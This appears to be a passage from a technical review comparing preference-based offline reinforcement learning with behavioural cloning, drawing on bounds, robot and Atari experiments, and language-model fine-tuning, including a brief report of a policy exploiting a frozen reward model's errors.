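To turn this into a theorem, they assume that the log covers the important parts of the best policy's behaviour. For some number $b$, every state-action pair that takes up at least $b/H$ of the best policy's time must make up at least $b$ of the log. They then give the bound, again without constants and logarithms, as

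$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{bN}} + \frac{H}{bN} + \sqrt{b} + \frac{C^*|S|}{N}$$

They set $b$ to about $\sqrt{H}/N$ and conclude that the shortfall grows only as $\sqrt H$, compared with $H$ for cloning. But with this choice, the term $H/(bN)$ equals $\sqrt H$. At a horizon of 100, that term alone is 10, and the whole bound is about 13. In a task that either succeeds or fails, returns run from 0 to 1. No policy can then fall short by more than 1, so a bound of 13 holds for every policy.

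With 100 states and a million rows, the best choice of $b$ is about 0.01, which lowers the bound to 0.21. That is still much larger than the 0.01 for cloning perfect data. The appendix proof also contains a term $|S|b$ that the stated result omits, and including it raises the smallest possible bound to about 0.51.

The problem isn't specific to these numbers. Whatever the value of $b$,

$$\frac{H}{bN} + |S|b \ge 2\sqrt{\frac{|S|H}{N}}$$

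and the right-hand side is larger than $|S|H/N$ whenever cloning's bound is below 1. The theorem therefore gives no case in which noisy data has a better guarantee than perfect expert data and cloning's own guarantee says anything useful. The earlier bounds do support a narrower claim, that reinforcement learning suffers less than cloning when both learn from the same imperfect log. Whether noisy data can replace expert data is a question for experiments.

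### Experiments with logged rewards

Kumar and colleagues used conservative Q-learning in these experiments, with and without careful tuning. Scripts generated the expert demonstrations for the four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze) and for robot-arm manipulation, while people provided them for the robot-hand tasks (Adroit). The table shows average success rates over three runs, in per cent.

| Task and expert data | Cloning | Conservative Q-learning, untuned | Conservative Q-learning, tuned |
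|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
| AntMaze, medium, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
| AntMaze, large | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AntMaze, large, varied starts | 1.3 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 |
| Hammer, human data | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Door, human data | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
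| Pen, human data | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 |

Without tuning, conservative Q-learning did worse than cloning on every task but one, which helps explain why it did so badly in the tests by Mandlekar and colleagues. With tuning, it clearly beat cloning on the three arm tasks. The results on human demonstrations were much closer. It did slightly better on hammering and pen-turning but worse on the door task, and every method scored zero on a fourth robot-hand task, moving an object. In the large maze, the 3.8-point lead with varied starts is smaller than the variation between runs.

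The tuning didn't require any new trials. When the learned values became extremely negative, Kumar and colleagues randomly switched off 40% of the value network's units during training to reduce overfitting. When the values stayed fairly stable, they used another adjustment that lets the network represent more detail. They also tuned cloning and reported its best checkpoint, which favoured cloning. This suggests that reinforcement learning has a real advantage on the arm tasks, but that getting it depends on diagnosing the training run correctly. They also cite a study by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov in which cloning did better when engineers could test only a few policies.

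For the same three arm tasks, they made noisy data with a script that sometimes failed, keeping the amount of data the same.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned Q-learning, expert data | Q-learning, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Here the noisy data was far more useful than the expert data. Conservative Q-learning on the noisy data succeeded in 92.4% of open-and-grasp trials, compared with 33.2% for cloning on the expert data. Conservative Q-learning reached only 51.9% on the expert data, so most of the gain came from changing the data. These results are much stronger evidence for using noisy data than the theorem is, but they don't show how well cloning would have done on the noisy data, or on only the successful trajectories in it.

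Results were similar on seven Atari games. Tuned conservative Q-learning beat cloning on expert data, and by a considerably larger margin on noisy data. A method that improved the logged behaviour only once did much worse than conservative Q-learning on the noisy data, even though the researchers tuned it by running policies in the games.

All of these rewards were already in the log, which therefore recorded which trials had succeeded. An unlabelled log lacks that information. A person could supply it by watching every trial and marking it as a success or failure, but that might take longer than making a few hundred comparisons. Errors in a learned reward could also reduce reinforcement learning's advantage over cloning. The arm tasks would be a good test, since the gap between the two methods there is large enough to remain even with a fairly poor reward model.

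### Preferences against cloning in Atari

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) contains the best-known direct comparison. Its main method first trained a policy to imitate expert demonstrations, then collected human comparisons of 1.7-second clips, fitted a reward model and trained the policy further by letting it play. The imitation baseline used the same demonstrations but no comparisons or further training through play.

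The combined method beat imitation in seven of the nine games according to the abstract, and in every game except Private Eye according to the results section. In six games, it won even with the smallest set of labels, about 1,100. It did better than people in Pong and Enduro, which the researchers say even perfect imitation couldn't achieve.

These wins don't show that comparisons are a better use of human time than demonstrations. The combined method had everything the imitator had, plus up to 6,800 labels, which would take about seven and a half hours at four seconds each. The imitator got no extra demonstrations to match that time. The combined method's policy also had 50 million steps of practice, so it could discover moves that the expert never made and get new comparisons about them, neither of which is possible with a fixed log.

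A script that read the game score supplied most of the labels. The researchers repeated the main experiment with labels from contractors who had no background in reinforcement learning. Training on the contractors' labels gave similar results in most games, better results in BeamRider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. This was partly because the contractors tended to favour clips in which the program seemed to be heading somewhere promising. The reward model then gave high scores to those movements themselves, and the program could get stuck repeating them without making progress.

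In another test, closer to offline conditions, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new program from scratch. The new program never did significantly better than the original, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. It exploited errors in the reward model, so its score under that model rose sharply while its real score collapsed. During the original training, annotators could see such behaviour and mark it down.

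With a fixed log, nobody sees what the new policy does until training ends, so annotators can't close such loopholes. Pessimism gives some protection but also rules out some of the new behaviour that let the Atari programs outperform their demonstrators.

### Comparisons on fixed data

In the experiments on Contrastive Preference Learning, a cloned policy had access to the same comparisons as its competitors. It trained first on every segment, then on only the segments that won their comparisons. These are success rates in per cent for the test with 10,000 scripted labels and exact positions.

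| Task | Cloning preferred segments | Learned reward and implicit Q-learning | Contrastive Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick from a bin | 67.0 | 75.0 | 83.2 |
| Press a button | 21.4 | 19.5 | 29.8 |
| Open a door | 63.6 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| Open a drawer | 63.5 | 76.2 | 79.1 |
| Slide a plate | 41.9 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Sweep an object | 50.9 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Average | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 |

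Both preference methods beat cloning by more than 11 points on average. All three used the same log and labels, so the difference can't come from extra human effort. It shows that keeping only the winner of each comparison discards useful information. Cloning the best 10% of trajectories, as judged by the true reward, didn't close the gap either, averaging only 48.2.

However, the test did not include expert demonstrations. All the policies were trained on behaviour that failed about half the time, and cloning a skilled operator might have beaten every method in the table.

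Other papers also test cloning but give it less information. On the nine locomotion logs where OPPO totalled 717.7, Kang and colleagues report a total of 429.2 for cloning. Cloning copied each log in full, including its worst trajectories, and used no labels. For the hopping logs, OPPO used 50,000 scripted comparisons, which would take a person about 56 hours at four seconds each.

With 500 labels instead of the full set, OPPO's total for the three hopping logs fell from 283.1 to 250.9, still well above cloning's 171.1. If people's answers were as good as the script's, half an hour of judging would therefore be enough for a clear gain over cloning the whole log.

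The cloning scores are less certain. Kang and colleagues took them from an earlier paper, which gives 36.6 on the walking log that combines medium and expert data. On the same kind of log, Li and colleagues got 103.0 from cloning, about the same as OPPO's 105.0. This log accounts for almost a quarter of OPPO's total lead, and that entire share may come from a badly trained clone.

Kang and colleagues also used human labels on demonstrations that Mandlekar and colleagues collected, which allows a rough comparison with good behavior cloning. The table shows success rates for moving a can.

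| Source of demonstrations | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory | Preference Transformer | OPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skilled operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 69.7 | 75.3 |
| Six operators | 86.0 | 100.0 | 50.5 | 86.7 |

The cloning scores are somewhat inflated because Mandlekar and colleagues reported the best result during training. Even so, the preference labels don't seem to have helped with the skilled operator's demonstrations, which were already worth copying. On the mixed demonstrations, where judgments of quality should have been most useful, OPPO roughly matched plain cloning and did worse than cloning with memory.

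The better route seems to depend more on the log than on the details of the preference method. Comparisons have done best when the log contains a lot of mediocre or aimless behaviour, while cloning is hard to beat when the log consists of skilled human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues found the same split. Cloning preferred segments failed at locomotion but beat two reward models at turning a pen.

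Recent work on real robots hasn't directly tested whether a fixed number of hours is better spent on judging or on demonstrating. The gains that Amin and colleagues reported for π\*0.6 support adding some judgment of quality to cloning, but they came from judging whole trials, not from comparing segments.

### Language models

Language models are the largest practical example of using demonstrations and preferences together. Developers typically begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning of example responses. People or other models then compare responses, and developers train the model on those choices, either through a reward model or directly with a method such as DPO. Fine-tuning makes the responses good enough to be worth comparing. Preference training can then favour the better ones, and it also uses the rejected ones, which cloning would ignore. If the model wrote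 the responses itself, the comparisons cover mistakes it actually makes. Telling a good answer from a bad one may also be easier to learn than writing a good answer.

The success of this recipe is encouraging for preference learning, but it is weaker evidence about learning from a robot's fixed log. A language model can easily write new responses for people to compare, and the effects of its actions are known, since each word is added to the text. Many methods also treat a whole response as one action, so they never have to join parts of different trajectories. With a robot's fixed log, the learner can't collect new attempts and has to infer the effects of actions from the data. The order of the two stages carries over best, because a cloned policy gives preference training a reasonable place to start.

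### Using both

Ibarz and colleagues tested how much demonstrations add to comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the program made no progress with comparisons alone, because random play almost never reached anything worth preferring, but adding demonstrations let it start learning. In Q\*bert, about 1,100 labels plus demonstrations worked better than 6,800 labels without them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same level of play.

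A fifth of the available demonstrations, typically a single game, improved the results significantly, and half worked about as well as all of them. When time is limited, it therefore seems sensible to record enough good attempts to show roughly how the task goes, then use the remaining time for comparisons. The right split may differ offline, where the demonstrations can't guide later practice and have to supply any movements that the log lacks.

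The bounds for true rewards show how this might work. Suppose a log of a million rows lacks some action the best policy needs, so $C^*$ is infinite. If we replace a tenth of the rows with perfect demonstrations, $C^*$ is at most 10. With 100 states and a horizon of 100, the bound for pessimistic reinforcement learning on the whole log becomes 0.42. The bound for cloning only the 100,000 demonstration rows is 0.1, so the rest of the log isn't worth using if the demonstrations are perfect. If the demonstrator makes mistakes on 1% of steps, cloning's bound rises to about 0.6, while the other stays at about 0.42. Using the whole log then has the better guarantee, although errors in a learned reward would narrow or reverse the difference.

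Demonstrations can also provide comparisons without an annotator. Ibarz and colleagues paired clips of the expert with clips of the program's early play, and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better. They added two of these pairs for every pair that an annotator judged at the start. The extra labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are hard to find. An engineer could do the same offline by pairing demonstrations with segments from the log.

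This shortcut assumes that the demonstrator is better than whatever is in the other clip. In Breakout, the human players hadn't used the strong strategy of sending the ball behind the wall, and the automatic labels made the program worse. Demonstrations also hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly and the program could do better without copying. Offline, an annotator could catch this problem by judging a sample of the automatically labeled pairs. If the annotator often prefers the log's segments, the demonstrations shouldn't automatically count as better.
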